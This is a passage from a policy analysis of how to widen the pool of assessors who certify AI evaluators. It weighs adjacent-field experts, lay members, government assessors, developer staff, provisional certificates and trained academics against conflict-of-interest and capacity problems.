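| Remedy | What it would help with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors from adjacent fields | Conflicts, shared errors | They need training and may misjudge specialist choices |
| Lay members | Favouritism, restriction of entry | They cannot judge technical work |
| Foreign or government assessors | Commercial rivalry | Security checks, and governments' own interests |
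| Developers' staff under recusal rules | Shortage of technical skill | They often have to withdraw, and the public may distrust them |
| Provisional certificates | The first year or two | Clients may overlook the word "provisional" |
| Training academics | Long-term supply | Slow, and uses experienced evaluators as teachers |

Adjacent fields seem the best place to start looking for more assessors. The British cyber security scheme requires only one of its two interviewers to come from the candidate's specialism. If the specialism of eight adopted that rule and had enough outsiders for the second place, a candidate from the largest organisation would need only one of three specialists to be free of conflicts. The chance of finding one would be 97% if 30% of specialists had conflicts and 88% if half did, compared with 78% and 50% if both assessors had to be specialists.

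A penetration tester could serve as the second assessor for a candidate who tests AI systems' hacking ability, and a statistician could do so for almost any candidate. Because these outsiders would tend to defer to the AI evaluation specialist on technical points, both assessors should write down their decisions before they confer.

Lay members could hear appeals and sit on the board that sets entry requirements. A former judge or an experienced complaints officer could notice that a panel had treated two candidates differently, or that an assessor had raised an objection unrelated to the standard. Interviews would still need the same number of specialists.

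Government evaluators have no commercial reason to fail a competitor, and the AI Security Institute probably has more technical staff than any of the nonprofits. But government evaluators also have ties to the rest of the field. METR is a partner of the institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so some officials would have to withdraw from cases involving METR staff. Foreign assessors may also have trouble getting access to files with national security implications. If a government both assessed evaluators and relied on their reports, it might favour people who gave it the answers it wanted.

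The developers employ the largest group of skilled people who could join the pool of assessors. If a tenth of the 373 people in Glass.ai's estimate were suitable, they would increase a pool of 60 by more than half. But employees should not assess anyone who has evaluated their company. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so employees of all five might have to withdraw from assessing an experienced candidate from METR. Former employees would be easier to use after a waiting period, if they no longer held shares. Current staff might be more useful writing examination tasks, because they would never learn which candidates took them.

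Provisional certificates could let newcomers work under supervision while the body trains assessors. They should last about a year, be labeled provisional on every report and expire automatically. Otherwise, a body short of assessors will keep extending them, and clients will stop distinguishing them from full certificates.

Recruiting academics would add assessors who have their own income and, in some cases, better training in measurement than the evaluators. But they need experience with frontier systems, and most can get it only through a developer or an evaluation group. If ten academics each worked on two evaluations under supervision, and each evaluation took 60 hours of a specialist's time, the training would take 1,200 hours. That is more than the 960 hours the 60 people in the earlier example would need to assess one another. The training would still probably be worth the time,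 because an academic trained in one year could assess for many years afterward.
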